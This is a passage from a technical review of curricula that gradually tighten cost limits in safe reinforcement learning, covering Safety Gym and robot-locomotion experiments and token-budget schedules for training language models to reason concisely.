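*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) shows how much the base for a percentage gain differs between tasks. With a limit of 20 on every Safety Gymnasium task, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 23.5 on Goal but only 1.8 on Push and 2.6 on Button. Another method ended at −2.7 on Button, and a percentage gain over a negative return is meaningless. The paper describes the returns on Push and Button as near zero for every method tested and concludes that those tasks can't be used to distinguish the methods at a limit of 20, so its main experiments assign each task its own limit. Push and Button are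 two of the three tasks in the annealing experiment.

The lower end of the PPO-Lagrangian range, 40%, may therefore be more informative. If it came from a task where the baseline already did well, such as Goal, it would be a substantial gain. Shperberg and colleagues don't say in the text which task each percentage came from or list the returns behind them, so checking this would require their learning curves.

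The coin toss between an unsafe policy and standing still is a useful minimum here too. With unconstrained PPO as the unsafe policy, it would earn about 1.3 on CarButton at an average cost of 25, which is some 150% more than PPO-Lagrangian's 0.5, without any annealing. A tenfold gain over PPO-Lagrangian would clearly beat the coin toss, but a 40% gain would fall short. Shperberg and colleagues didn't make this comparison, which would be more informative than a percentage of a failed baseline's return.

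### What caused the gains?

Even if the gains are large, they may not all come from lowering the limit gradually. The experiment leaves room for three other explanations.

One is tuning, since Shperberg and colleagues ran PPO-Lagrangian and CPO with Safety Gym's default settings but briefly tuned the convergence tolerances of the dynamic version. Results differed by at most 11% across the tolerances they tried, which is small compared with a gain of 40% or more, but not compared with the 15% gain at the bottom of CPO's range. Safety Gym's settings are also a fair starting point, because Ray and colleagues had chosen them by hand for training under a fixed limit. Still, if the default λ rises too fast for level 2, a schedule and a smaller step size might both fix the problem, and the smaller step size would add no violations.

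In *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, Toonen and Simão kept the cost limit at 5 and made the environment harder in stages. Before comparing agents trained with and without this curriculum, they tuned PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier settings for the agents without it. The same step would have made the tests of annealing more convincing.

The noise may also contribute to the dynamic version's lead over the linear schedule. Unlike the fixed schedules, the dynamic version adjusts its timing to the agent and adds noise to a policy that has settled above the limit. That noise could help an agent escape a local optimum regardless of how the limit changes. The experiment has no baseline with a fixed limit and the same noise, so it can't show how much of the lead comes from timing. Noise can't explain the gains of the fixed schedules, which add none.

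The paper compares agents that train under the final limit throughout with agents whose limit tightens gradually. The most important gap is that it does not test agents that first train with no limit and then switch to the final limit in a single step. Such agents would explore freely at first without needing a schedule. If they did as well as the annealed agents, the shape of the schedule would hardly matter and designers could skip it. If they went back to standing still after the switch, as the calculation for Point suggests they might, tightening the limit gradually would matter.

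*Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (2023) comes close to this missing test. Its method, SIM, improves a policy by imitating its good trajectories and avoiding its bad ones. The initial policy trains under a looser limit than the real one. Many of its trajectories break the strict limit, but a considerable number meet it, and these tend to be better than those from a policy trained under the strict limit. The paper reports that this loose start clearly improves final performance. The limit is not tightened gradually, so the result suggests that a single switch can be enough. But SIM can pick out the trajectories that already meet the strict limit and learn from those. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO have no such filter, so after a sudden switch they have to change the whole policy at once and are likely to lose what the agent has learned.

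### Tests by other groups

No other group appears to have published a rerun of the Safety Gym experiment. Several have used or tested related ideas, but with different algorithms, types of limit or baselines.

The closest thing to an outside test of loose-to-strict schedules is *Spend Smart, Learn Fast*, a 2025 student project at Eindhoven University of Technology by Rayan, de los Santos Verrijp and colleagues. They used an algorithm that gives the agent its remaining cost budget as an input, so a single policy can learn to behave differently under different budgets. The usual procedure draws the budget for each training episode at random. They instead set it with linear, exponential and cosine schedules, and compared schedules that tighten the budget with ones that loosen it.

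The gains over random budgets were small and mixed. In a driving simulator, a linear schedule from loose to strict raised the average return slightly and left the rate of violations unchanged, while an exponential one led to faster but less stable learning. In a dialogue task, where an agent asks questions to fill in missing information, the linear schedule lowered cost and kept the agent within the limit about as often as random budgets did. These gains are far below several hundred percent, partly because random budgets already expose the agent to loose limits in some episodes, so it never faces the constantly strict limits that make PPO-Lagrangian stall. The order of the limits seems to matter a little once the agent experiences a range of them.

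Other researchers have built a loosening period into larger methods. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the total cost expected for the episode. In an example with a limit of 25, the weight is about 1 for most costs below the limit, 0.67 at an expected cost of 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −242 at 30. This would turn the rewards of an untrained agent over the limit into enormous penalties. Zhang and Guo therefore start with a threshold that is a multiple of d and lower it linearly to d over a set number of epochs, so the weight drops steeply only at higher costs early in training. They report a better balance of return and safety than earlier methods, but the weighting and the schedule both contribute to that result.

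Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, make a similar change to CPO by adding an extra budget for unsafe transitions early in training and shrinking it later. They report a large gain in performance over other algorithms at the same final limit. Their work appeared only a few months before Shperberg and colleagues' first short paper. They also found that the cost gradually comes down to the limit, which is encouraging for CPO because its annealed versions kept breaking the limit in Safety Gym.

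Annealing relies on a looser limit making the task easier to learn, which isn't true for every algorithm. *OmniPiano* (2026) tests the effect of loosening the limit in a simulation where four robotic hands play the piano and the cost measures the power their actuators use. The paper trains CPO and another constrained algorithm, CUP, under fixed limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. Each run lasts 5 million steps, with three seeds per limit.

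CPO's results fit the case for annealing. It earned less reward and hit the right keys less accurately at the two strict limits than at the two loose ones. CUP didn't improve consistently as the limit rose, and its accuracy at the end of training was lowest at 144, the loosest limit. For an algorithm like CUP, a loose start might bring no benefit for a later, stricter stage to preserve. The comparison used only three seeds, and it can't settle whether annealing would help CPO either. A loose limit permits more behaviour, so some of CPO's higher reward at 43.2 and 144 may come from playing that the strict limits forbid. The experiment would have to continue training while lowering the limit to show whether CPO keeps any of the skill it gained.

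The most direct support for annealing comes from work on a different kind of limit. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) reward the agent only if the whole episode stays within the limit, so an untrained agent under the final limit may never receive any reward. They prove that an agent searching a tree of choices learns faster when the limit starts loose and tightens than when the final limit applies from the start. They also report gains in a navigation task and in mathematical reasoning with language models. They adjust the limit according to how often the current policy succeeds, rather than on a fixed schedule.

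## Can the limit be set from the agent's own progress?

The dynamic version of CLiC lowers the limit only after the agent's results have levelled off. Other methods also change the limit based on the agent's results, but they use different results, and one of them raises the limit.

The idea is older than CLiC. Ma and colleagues credit a 2022 workshop paper by Fan Yang, Zhou, Sikchi and Held, *Self-Paced Policy Optimization with Safety Constraints*, with showing that a curriculum on the cost limit can earn more reward than a fixed limit. *Exploring Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision Making* (Yang, 2023) presents the method in a chapter that shares the workshop paper's title. The agent first trains with PPO-Lagrangian under a relaxed limit, and the algorithm tightens the limit when the agent can easily satisfy it. For example, a simulated car can learn to drive fast and then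 safely, which keeps it out of the local optimum of driving safely but slowly.

Yang compared this with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian on Safety Gym's Point robot, at several levels of the Goal, Button and Push tasks. In most of them, the self-paced agent finished with a higher return and complied with the limit about as well. Yang also simulated a vehicle that had to follow a path at a set speed without leaving the path. The self-paced agent's lead in return over PPO-Lagrangian grew with the required speed. But at 5 metres per second it never converged to a safe policy, so it could not be deployed despite its higher return.

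Yang's method adjusts the limit according to the agent's performance. Ma and colleagues object that earlier work of this kind, including Yang's method and Simmer, relies on an expert to choose before training how the limit will change. That objection fits Yang's method poorly, though it fits some of the experiments with Simmer better.

### A budget the agent can see

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, introduced Simmer, which changes both the limit and what the agent observes. In an ordinary CMDP, the agent need not know how much cost it has already incurred in the current episode. Simmer adds this information to the agent's observations as a number z, the remaining budget, an idea taken from *Saute RL*:

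z_0 = d

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_C

Here c_t is the cost at step t and γ_C is the discount factor for costs. Without discounting, γ_C is 1 and z is the limit minus the cost so far. If Point has spent 10 steps in hazards under a limit of d = 25, z is 15. An episode stays within the limit if and only if z is at least zero at the end.

Sootla and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a robot that must cross a hazard to reach its goal. It can take either of two intersecting routes. Each route stays within the budget, but switching between them at the intersection can exceed it. If the policy's only input is the robot's surroundings, it can't determine at the intersection which route the robot took, and so whether switching is safe. Adding z to the input gives the policy the information it needs to determine whether switching is safe.

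The extra observation, z, may account for much of the benefit by itself. Sootla and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian to swing a pendulum upright, with a cost for passing through part of the arc and a limit on average cost. With default settings, the algorithm had trouble converging. When they added z and kept the limit fixed, the average cost almost never exceeded the limit. They concede that tuning could also have improved the original algorithm, and conclude that adjusting the budget during training may be unnecessary for average limits, at least on simple tasks like this one.

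### A budget that starts tight

Simmer raises the budget from a strict starting value to the target, the reverse of annealing. Sootla and colleagues noticed that agents with lower budgets usually produced smaller bursts of cost. They suggest that a policy can quickly learn extremely unsafe actions, and that a strict budget keeps the resulting bursts small. They mainly aim to reduce violations during training, whereas CLiC allows more of them to get a better final policy.

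They assume that the agent can solve the task under every budget as the budget increases. This assumption excludes the cases where a loose start should help most, such as the river crossing in RiverGrid.

Sootla and colleagues designed two controllers to choose the budget. PI Simmer borrows a standard method from control engineering. The designer supplies a schedule of reference budgets, and after each epoch of training the controller compares the agent's cost with the reference:

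error = reference − cost

change in budget = K_p × error + K_i × (sum of recent errors)

K_p and K_i are small positive numbers, and the controller caps the size of each change. On the pendulum, Sootla and colleagues used K_p = 0.01 and K_i = 0.005. Suppose the reference and the current budget are both 15, but the agent's cost is 25. The error is −10, so the budget falls by 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, to 14.85. If the cost is 25 again in the next epoch, the errors sum to −20 and the budget falls by 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Repeated violations therefore tighten the budget faster and faster. The full version also smooths the error and stops the sum from building up while the cap limits the changes.

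Q Simmer needs only a list of possible budgets, without a timetable. It treats the choice of budget as a small reinforcement learning problem of its own, in which a second learner moves one place down the list, stays, or moves one place up. Its reward depends on how the agent's cost compares with the current budget:

| Agent's cost | Lower the budget | Keep it | Raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above the budget | 2 | −1 | −1 |
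| Close to the budget | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearly below the budget | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The learner usually takes the action that has paid best so far and occasionally picks one at random.

Sootla and colleagues tested both controllers on the pendulum under a stricter rule that every episode must stay within the limit. Both controllers broke the limit in fewer episodes than the same algorithm with a fixed budget. PI Simmer did better than Q Simmer, but it also started with more information, because the designer had to decide in advance when the reference budget should rise. Neither prevented an initial burst of violations. Sootla and colleagues see no way to prevent one without further assumptions about the environment, which fits the theoretical results on safe baselines.

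They also review a 2020 method by Turchetta and colleagues in which a teacher adjusts the limit. The teacher monitors a zone that contains every unsafe state and some nearby states. When the student enters the zone, the teacher moves it elsewhere and gives it no reward. Each intervention has its own zone and its own cost limits, and the teacher earns reward when the student improves. If the limits are tight enough, every policy that satisfies them also satisfies the real limit, so the student can practise without being given the full cost budget. The teacher must be trained before it can help, so the method makes sense mainly when a designer can reuse the teacher on other tasks.

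### What the Safety Gym tests of Simmer measured

On Safety Gym, Sootla and colleagues used a fixed schedule instead of either controller. They raised the budget from 10 to 25 in increments of 5, with 200 epochs between increases. At 53,248 steps per epoch, the agent trained for about 32 million steps before it reached the final limit, more than three times as long as a whole run in the CLiC experiment. The underlying algorithm was PID Lagrangian, Stooke and colleagues' version of the Lagrangian method with extra control terms. The table compares PID Lagrangian with and without Simmer and gives the final cost in brackets.

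| Task (level 1) | Return with Simmer | Return without | Cost rate with Simmer | Cost rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 25.2 (24.6) | 26.2 (25.6) | 0.0177 | 0.0251 |
| PointButton | 10.4 (24.4) | 10.5 (24.0) | 0.0183 | 0.0256 |
| PointPush | 10.3 (25.9) | 10.5 (23.6) | 0.0177 | 0.0228 |
| CarGoal | 24.0 (25.3) | 27.5 (22.7) | 0.0178 | 0.0255 |
| CarButton | 1.9 (26.0) | 1.1 (25.0) | 0.0181 | 0.0255 |
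| CarPush | 8.0 (17.6) | 6.7 (19.4) | 0.0144 | 0.0201 |

Simmer lowered the cost rate by 22% to 30%. Most of this reduction follows from the schedule. An agent that spent equal time at limits of 10, 15, 20 and 25, and matched each one exactly, would have an average cost of 17.5 and a cost rate of 0.0175. Five of the six measured rates are between 0.0177 and 0.0183. The agents seem to have kept to whatever limit applied at the time, so a lower average limit led to a lower average cost.

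A strict early limit does not always trap agents, and it did little lasting harm to returns on most of these tasks. Agents that started with a limit of 10 finished within 4% of those that trained at 25 throughout on the three Point tasks, and 13% behind them on CarGoal. They finished ahead on CarPush and CarButton, although the CarButton returns were tiny for both groups.

This doesn't contradict the improvements from annealing. The CLiC experiment used the harder level 2 and a Lagrangian method without the extra control terms. Unlike the other agents, the Simmer agents could also see their remaining budget, and Sootla and colleagues chose the controller gains separately for the two groups. We can't tell from the table how a strict start would have worked without these advantages.

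Agents also still got stuck in local optima. On PointPush, some runs reached a return of about 15 and others only about 5, with stable learning curves in both cases. Sootla and colleagues conclude that the way to fix this is to explore better for return.

### Alternating between return and cost

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization or ACPO, begins with a loose limit and repeats two stages. In the first stage, the agent earns as much return as it can within the current limit, and that return becomes a floor. In the second, the agent lowers its cost as far as it can without dropping below the floor, and the cost it reaches becomes the new limit. When neither stage makes further progress, the algorithm moves the limit towards its target:

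Δd = k_p(d_target − d_old)

Here d_old is the cost the agent has settled at and k_p is a positive constant. If that cost is too high, a third stage, which Ma and colleagues call projection, searches the policies that meet the new limit, d_old + Δd, for the one closest to the current policy.

An invented example shows two rounds for Point, with a target of 25, a starting limit of 100 and k_p = 0.5:

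| Step | Condition | Return reached | Cost reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, raise return | cost at most 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Round 1, lower cost | return at least 20 | 20 | 70 |
| Round 2, raise return | cost at most 70 | 23 | 70 |
| Round 2, lower cost | return at least 23 | 23 | 60 |

In the first round, Point learns to reach goals and then to reach them with fewer collisions. In the second, it finds a slightly better route under the tighter limit and again removes the collisions it can avoid without losing return. Suppose it then stops improving at a cost of 60. The target is 25, so Δd = 0.5 × (25 − 60) = −17.5 and the new limit is 42.5. Projection might leave Point with a return of 18 at that cost, and the two stages then repeat to try to recover some of the lost return.

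The constant k_p controls how abruptly the limit falls. If the alternating stages made no further difference to cost, k_p = 0.5 would halve the remaining gap to 25 each time, giving limits of 42.5, 33.8, 29.4 and 27.2. Setting k_p to 1 would move the limit straight to 25. The designer still has to choose k_p and the starting limit, and so has to judge how fast to tighten.

Unlike CLiC, ACPO can also raise the limit. If Point settled at a cost of 10, the formula would give Δd = 7.5 and a new limit of 17.5.

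Both stages use IPO, the barrier method of Liu and colleagues. Each new limit equals the cost the agent has just reached, so the agent starts the next stage at that limit, where the barrier penalty would be infinite. Ma and colleagues cap the penalty, which presumably keeps the updates finite.

### What the theorem covers

Ma and colleagues prove a bound on how much an agent can lose between one round and the next. Let g_k be the return floor in round k, n_1 and n_2 the largest number of updates in each of the two stages, and ε the size of the trust region. Then:

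g_k − g_{k−1} ≥ −√(2ε) γ (n_1 + n_2) M / (1 − γ)²

M is the largest average reward advantage that any single update produces in any state. A matching bound limits how far the cost limit can rise. The bound on the return allows it to fall by a limited amount, although Ma and colleagues describe these updates as monotonic.

In practice, the bound permits almost any fall in return. The Safety Gymnasium experiments used γ = 0.99, ε = 0.02, n_1 = 10 and n_2 = 5, which makes the right-hand side about −29,700 M. If rewards lie between 0 and r at each step, the discounted return cannot exceed 100r. The bound therefore excludes no possible fall unless M is below about r/300, which is a very small advantage for an agent that is still learning.

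The theorem also does not cover projection, for which Ma and colleagues say they still hope to find a guarantee. Projection brings the agent to its target when the other two stages settle above it, and it is the step most likely to destroy something the agent has learned. The proof does not ensure that the agent ever reaches the target limit or recovers the return it loses on the way.

### ACPO in Safety Gymnasium

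Ma and colleagues trained ACPO and four other algorithms on four tasks with a target of 25 and five seeds each. In the two Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circle and incurs cost for leaving a permitted area. The table gives return, with cost in brackets, for all but one algorithm.

| Task | ACPO | IPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal | 26.5 (26.9) | 25.5 (27.5) | 20.7 (21.0) | 19.8 (27.7) |
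| PointGoal | 22.4 (26.7) | 20.8 (27.9) | 23.3 (33.5) | 17.2 (26.4) |
| CarCircle | 14.0 (24.3) | 13.9 (26.8) | 13.1 (151.6) | 13.8 (35.1) |
| PointCircle | 27.1 (1.1) | 31.5 (6.2) | 24.8 (92.0) | 32.7 (12.9) |

IPO is the most useful comparison, because ACPO uses the same optimiser. ACPO earned 8% more reward than IPO on PointGoal, 4% more on CarGoal and about the same on CarCircle, with a slightly lower cost each time. These gains are small compared with the variation between seeds.

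On both Goal tasks, ACPO finished slightly above the limit. Ma and colleagues count the cost closest to 25 as the best, so they score this as a success. Under Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, PPO-Lagrangian would rank first on CarGoal with a return of 20.7, because only it met the limit.

The PointCircle result is harder to explain. ACPO ended with a cost of 1.1 and a return 14% below IPO's, which is the overcaution the method is meant to prevent. With a cost so far below 25, the formula for Δd should have raised the limit considerably. Ma and colleagues suggest that the task is too simple to benefit from extra exploration. That would explain why ACPO did no better than IPO, but hardly why it did worse. Alternatively, the second stage may have pushed cost down too late in training for the limit to recover.

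### Limits that follow a walking robot's cost

Engineers who train legged robots have a different reason to adjust limits. A robot that has just started to learn breaks many limits at once, because it falls over, hits the ground with its knees and overloads its joints. A barrier method can't start from a policy that breaks the limits.

Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, solve this by placing each limit just above the robot's current cost. Before every update, they set it to:

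L = max(d, J_C + αd)

Here d is the final limit, J_C is the cost of the current policy and α is a small positive number. With d = 25 and α = 0.02, a policy with a cost of 60 gets a limit of 60.5. If the next policy has a cost of 58, the limit becomes 58.5. Once cost falls to 24.5 or below, the limit stays at 25.

The formula uses no schedule and makes the barrier valid for any starting policy as long as d is above zero. At d = 0, the added margin disappears and the barrier is undefined again. Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting a small positive limit for events that should never happen.

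In IPO, the weight on cost is 1 / (t(L − J_C)), where t sets the strength of the barrier. Under this rule, the gap L − J_C is always αd while the policy's cost is above d, so the weight at the start of each update is 1 / (tαd). In effect, the rule applies a fixed penalty until the robot comes within the limit. With t = 100, α = 0.02 and d = 25, the weight is 0.02 whether the cost is 60 or 600.

A fixed weight of this size avoids the trap in the earlier example, where Point gave up clumsy driving once the weight passed 0.033. But a weight that never rises may be too weak to make the agent safe. Suppose Point drives recklessly, with a return of 25 and a cost of 100, while careful driving would bring a return of 20 and a cost of 20. At a weight of 0.02, reckless driving scores 23 and careful driving 19.6, so Point would keep driving recklessly and the limit would stay at 100.5. The limit can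 also go back up when the cost does.

Kim and colleagues' results agree with this analysis. They trained a four-legged robot called Raibo with a limit of 0.35 on unwanted body motion, such as bouncing and rolling. With what appear to be the standard settings, t = 100 and α = 0.02, the robot's unwanted motion finished at 0.32. Making either t or α ten times larger makes the weight ten times smaller, and with these changes the motion finished above the limit, at 0.45 and 0.44. Their algorithm rescales the advantages before each update, so the weight has different units from the one in the example, but it depends on t and α in the same way.

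With suitable settings, the method handles many limits at once. Kim and colleagues imposed eleven limits on quantities such as joint angles, joint speeds, torques, body contacts and gait, and needed only three reward terms. In simulation, they trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms, and every robot met all its limits. They then ran the controllers on two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, over slopes, stairs, leaves and loose planks. During about 25 minutes of outdoor walking, Raibo exceeded its permitted ranges for joint angle, speed and torque at rates of 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all below the limit of 0.025.

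### Penalties that grow with skill

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, keep each physical limit fixed and change what happens when the robot breaks it. CaT stands for Constraints as Terminations. Each violation creates a chance p that the robot loses all further reward, including the reward for that step. The simulation carries on regardless, and the algorithm simply multiplies present and future rewards by 1 − p. For each limit:

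p = p_max × min(1, v / v_max)

Here v is how far the robot exceeds the limit at that step, and v_max is a running average of the largest excess in recent batches. If the robot breaks several limits at once, the highest p applies.

For most limits, p_max rises from 0.05 to 0.25 over training. The scale v_max comes from the robot's own behaviour, so the method combines a preset schedule with an adaptive part. For example, the motors of the robot, Solo-12, should not apply more than 3 newton-metres of torque. If the largest recent excess early in training is 2 newton-metres, an excess of 0.5 gives p = 0.05 × 0.25, or about 0.013. If the largest recent excess has shrunk to 0.5 late in training, the same violation gives p = 0.25. The penalty is then 20 times as large, partly because of the schedule and partly because the robot has improved.

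The low starting value matters because the robot breaks limits almost constantly early in training. If it breaks a limit by the maximum at every step, it keeps about 60% of a reward ten steps ahead when p is 0.05, about 6% when p is 0.25, and nothing when p is 1.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this last case directly. They trained simulated robots to walk on flat ground, with four seeds per method:

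| Method | Total reward | Time with excess torque |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation ends all reward | 0 | not applicable |
| p_max = 1 for every limit from the start | 0 | not applicable |
| N-P3O, a penalty method | 593 | 8% |
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |

Both strict versions failed completely. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it gets no reward to learn from. This is the clearest demonstration on a realistic robot that stopping reward after a violation can prevent learning.

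The comparison by Chane-Sane and colleagues is weaker evidence that gradual tightening helps. They compare a p_max that rises to 0.25 with one that is always 1, but not with one that stays at 0.25 or at 0.05, so a mild constant setting might have worked just as well. They also kept p_max at 1 throughout for knee contacts, body contacts and excessive foot impacts. The robot still learned, so a few strict limits need not stop an agent from learning as long as it can meet them early and the other limits are lenient.

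The trained policies then controlled Solo-12 on a real obstacle course of stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. In 10 attempts per obstacle with each of four policies, the robot succeeded 79% of the time and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A version that treated following the commanded speed as another limit, instead of rewarding it, succeeded 91% of the time but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

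Some limits should also depend on the terrain. CaT normally enforces rules about walking style, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground. When Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced them everywhere, success fell to 34%, because a robot can't climb a platform without tilting its body.

All training for Kim and colleagues' robots and for Solo-12 took place in simulation. The physical robots ran only finished policies, so they never operated under a loose limit. Kim and colleagues state that safe exploration is unimportant when a robot trains in a simulator.

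### Adaptive limits against preset schedules

An adaptive limit is more complicated than a preset schedule, so it is only worth using if it performs better. Few experiments compare the two directly. In the CLiC experiment, which did, the adaptive limit performed better, but added noise may account for part of the difference.

Ma and colleagues made the other direct comparison. They trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Go1, to follow speed commands while keeping each of eight costs within a limit of 2 per episode. One competing method, IPO-C, was IPO with limits that fell gradually from a large value to 2 on a preset schedule. The table shows returns, divided by the maximum episode length, and the two costs that differed most between methods, all averaged over five runs.

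| Method | Return | Cost of abrupt actions | Cost of vertical motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 0.93 | 1.44 | 0.86 |
| IPO-C (preset schedule) | 0.86 | 1.52 | 0.60 |
| IPO (fixed limits) | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (fixed limits) | 0.81 | 0.29 | 1.04 |

Every method met every limit. ACPO earned 8% more than IPO-C, a larger difference than variation between runs would likely produce. The preset schedule earned almost no more than fixed limits. IPO-C earned a high return while its limits were loose, then lost much of its lead as they tightened.

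Ma and colleagues attribute ACPO's advantage to its second stage, which lowers cost while holding return above the floor. If they are right, the benefit comes from protecting what the agent has learned, and it may matter less whether the limit follows the agent's progress. Combining a preset schedule with the same floor would test this, but the experiment did not include that combination. The experiment also covered only one task and one schedule, and a slower or differently shaped schedule might have lost less.

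Sootla and colleagues provide an indirect comparison with PI Simmer, which follows a preset budget schedule but departs from it in response to violations. One setting controls how quickly it reacts. When it reacted very slowly, the budget stayed close to the schedule and the pendulum agent kept breaking the limit. Faster reactions made violations less frequent, but the budget moved more and swung sharply early in training. This result favours an adaptive budget for reducing violations during training, which is a different goal from the higher final return that ACPO and CLiC are designed to achieve.

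Work from 2025 has not settled the matter, because the adaptive limit (Tzannetos and colleagues) and the preset schedules (Zhang and Guo; Rayan and colleagues) were tested on different problems.

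## Does tightening a budget also help when training language models?

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they want a model to reason briefly. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token they write, which is a word or part of a word, takes time and computing power. A developer can train a model to be brief by giving it a reward of 1 only if the answer is right and the whole response stays within a token limit. Each response is an episode, and its cost is the number of tokens it uses.

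A tight token limit can leave a language model with almost no rewards to learn from. Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts and usually takes about 140 tokens, but the final limit is 14 and only one attempt in 1,000 is both correct and that short. Common training algorithms sample a group of attempts at each problem and reinforce those that score above the group's average. A group of eight attempts has only a 0.8% chance of containing a success. In all other groups, every attempt scores zero, so the model learns nothing. If the limit is instead 100 tokens and 20% of attempts succeed, 83% of groups contain a success. Training on those groups makes short correct answers more common, so the developer can then lower the limit and still see successes.

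### Choosing the next limit

Tzannetos and colleagues use this all-or-nothing reward. For each problem, their method stores the model's last 10 or 15 attempts. It then finds the lowest limit, no lower than the final limit, at which at least half of those attempts would have earned the reward.

For example, suppose six of ten stored attempts are correct, with lengths of 60, 75, 90, 110, 130 and 150 tokens. A limit of 130 tokens rewards five of the ten, which is half, so 130 becomes the next limit. If only three attempts were correct, no limit could reward half, and the next limit would be the lowest one that rewards all three. The calculation reuses attempts from training, so it needs no extra sampling. Each problem has its own limit, so a hard problem can keep a loose limit while others tighten.

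Their theorem covers an agent that chooses left or right at each of H levels of a tree. Only the leftmost of the 2^H endpoints meets the final limit, so an agent choosing at random needs 2^H attempts on average to find it. Under the curriculum, the first limit allows the left half of the endpoints, which teaches the agent to start by going left. The next limit allows the left quarter, and so on, so the number of attempts grows only as H³. With a 5% chance of error at each level, their formula gives about 2,750 attempts at depth 12, compared with 4,096 under the final limit alone, and about 12,400 at depth 20, compared with more than a million.

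These figures are for a partly trained agent. At depth 20, the theorem guarantees only that the agent goes left about 90% of the time at each level, so it reaches the correct endpoint in about 14% of attempts. That is still often enough for training to continue.

The proof also assumes that lower-cost endpoints always lie further left, so every loose limit steers the agent the right way. If low-cost endpoints were scattered evenly over the tree, turning left and turning right would earn the same reward under the first limit, and the agent would learn nothing about its first turn. Token limits probably fit the assumption fairly well, because a model can often drop a few words from a correct solution and still get the answer right.

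### Results against the final limit

Tzannetos and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and MetaMath-Llemma-7B, on two sets of school mathematics problems, SVAMP and the harder GSM8K. For Qwen, the final limit on each problem was 10% of the length of the untrained model's response. For MetaMath, it was 20% on SVAMP and 35% on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly within the limit at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

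| Training method | SVAMP, Qwen | SVAMP, MetaMath | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive limit for each problem | 74 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| One adaptive limit for all problems | 63 | 62 | 48 | 46 |
| Length penalty | 69 | 54 | 50 | 47 |
| Preset exponential schedule | 55 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| Random limits | 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Final limit throughout | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training at the final limit failed completely in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the model scored zero after 100,000 attempts but 59% after 250,000, so the strict limit only delayed learning.

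In that fourth case, Tzannetos and colleagues also measured response length. The untrained model was right 77% of the time and used about 138 tokens. Training at the final limit produced a model that was right 61% of the time and used 5 tokens, while the curriculum produced one that was right 74% of the time and used 3 tokens. With no limit, the trained model was right 91% of the time and used 121 tokens. The final limit leaves no room for written reasoning, which presumably explains some of the 17-point gap between the curriculum and training with no limit.

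The curriculum's lead over the length penalty is much smaller, at 5 to 10 points. The penalty gives correct answers less reward the longer they are, so a long correct answer still earns something. For Qwen on GSM8K, the penalty was ahead halfway through training, at 52% to 43%. Most of the improvement over the final limit therefore seems to come from giving the model some usable reward, and a curriculum is only one way to do that.

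The results favour adaptive limits over preset ones more clearly than the robot experiments did. Even a single adaptive limit for all problems beat the preset schedule in every case. Random limits did very badly, although Rayan and colleagues had found them nearly as good as schedules. This is probably because the model here, unlike their agent, isn't given its limit, so it can't give short answers only on the attempts that need them.

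### Tightening on a timetable

Other developers have lowered token limits during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists shrinking budgets as one way to control length. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites ThinkPrune, a 2025 method that progressively lowers the limit.

Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, compared tightening a token target on a preset schedule with fixing it at its final value. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B for 600 steps and multiplied the target by 0.7 every 150 steps, so it fell from 256 tokens to 179, 125 and finally about 87. The baseline had a target of 87 throughout. The total reward is the sum of separate rewards for correctness, formatting and length. The length reward peaks at the target and falls to zero at twice the target, but a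 correct answer of any length still earns the correctness reward, which makes this scheme more forgiving than an all-or-nothing reward.

The table gives accuracy, with average token counts in brackets where reported for both models. GSM+ contains altered GSM8K problems, and MATH500 contains 500 competition problems.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fixed target of 87 | Target lowered from 256 to 87 |
|---|---|---|---|
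| GSM8K | GSM8K | 82.7% (87) | 86.2% (89) |
| GSM8K | SVAMP | 77.7% | 85.0% |
| GSM8K | GSM+ | 62.8% | 67.6% |
| MATH500 | MATH500 | 38.8% (179) | 43.4% (137) |

The schedule raised accuracy by 3.5 to 7.3 points over the fixed target, but the model with the fixed target still learned. On GSM8K, the fixed-target model shortened its responses from 258 tokens to a third of that and lost less than a point of accuracy. The MATH500 result is weaker evidence because the model was tested on the same 500 problems it trained on, and neither MATH500 model came close to 87 tokens.

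One of their variants addresses a question that the Safety Gym experiment with CLiC left open, namely whether the limit has to fall gradually. It kept the target at 256 for the first half of training and then dropped it straight to 87. Averaged over five test sets, this model scored 52.4% with 248 tokens, compared with 57.9% and 135 tokens for the model whose target fell in three smaller steps. On MATH500, the single drop led to an accuracy of only 9.8%, compared with 37.4%. (Both models trained on GSM8K.)

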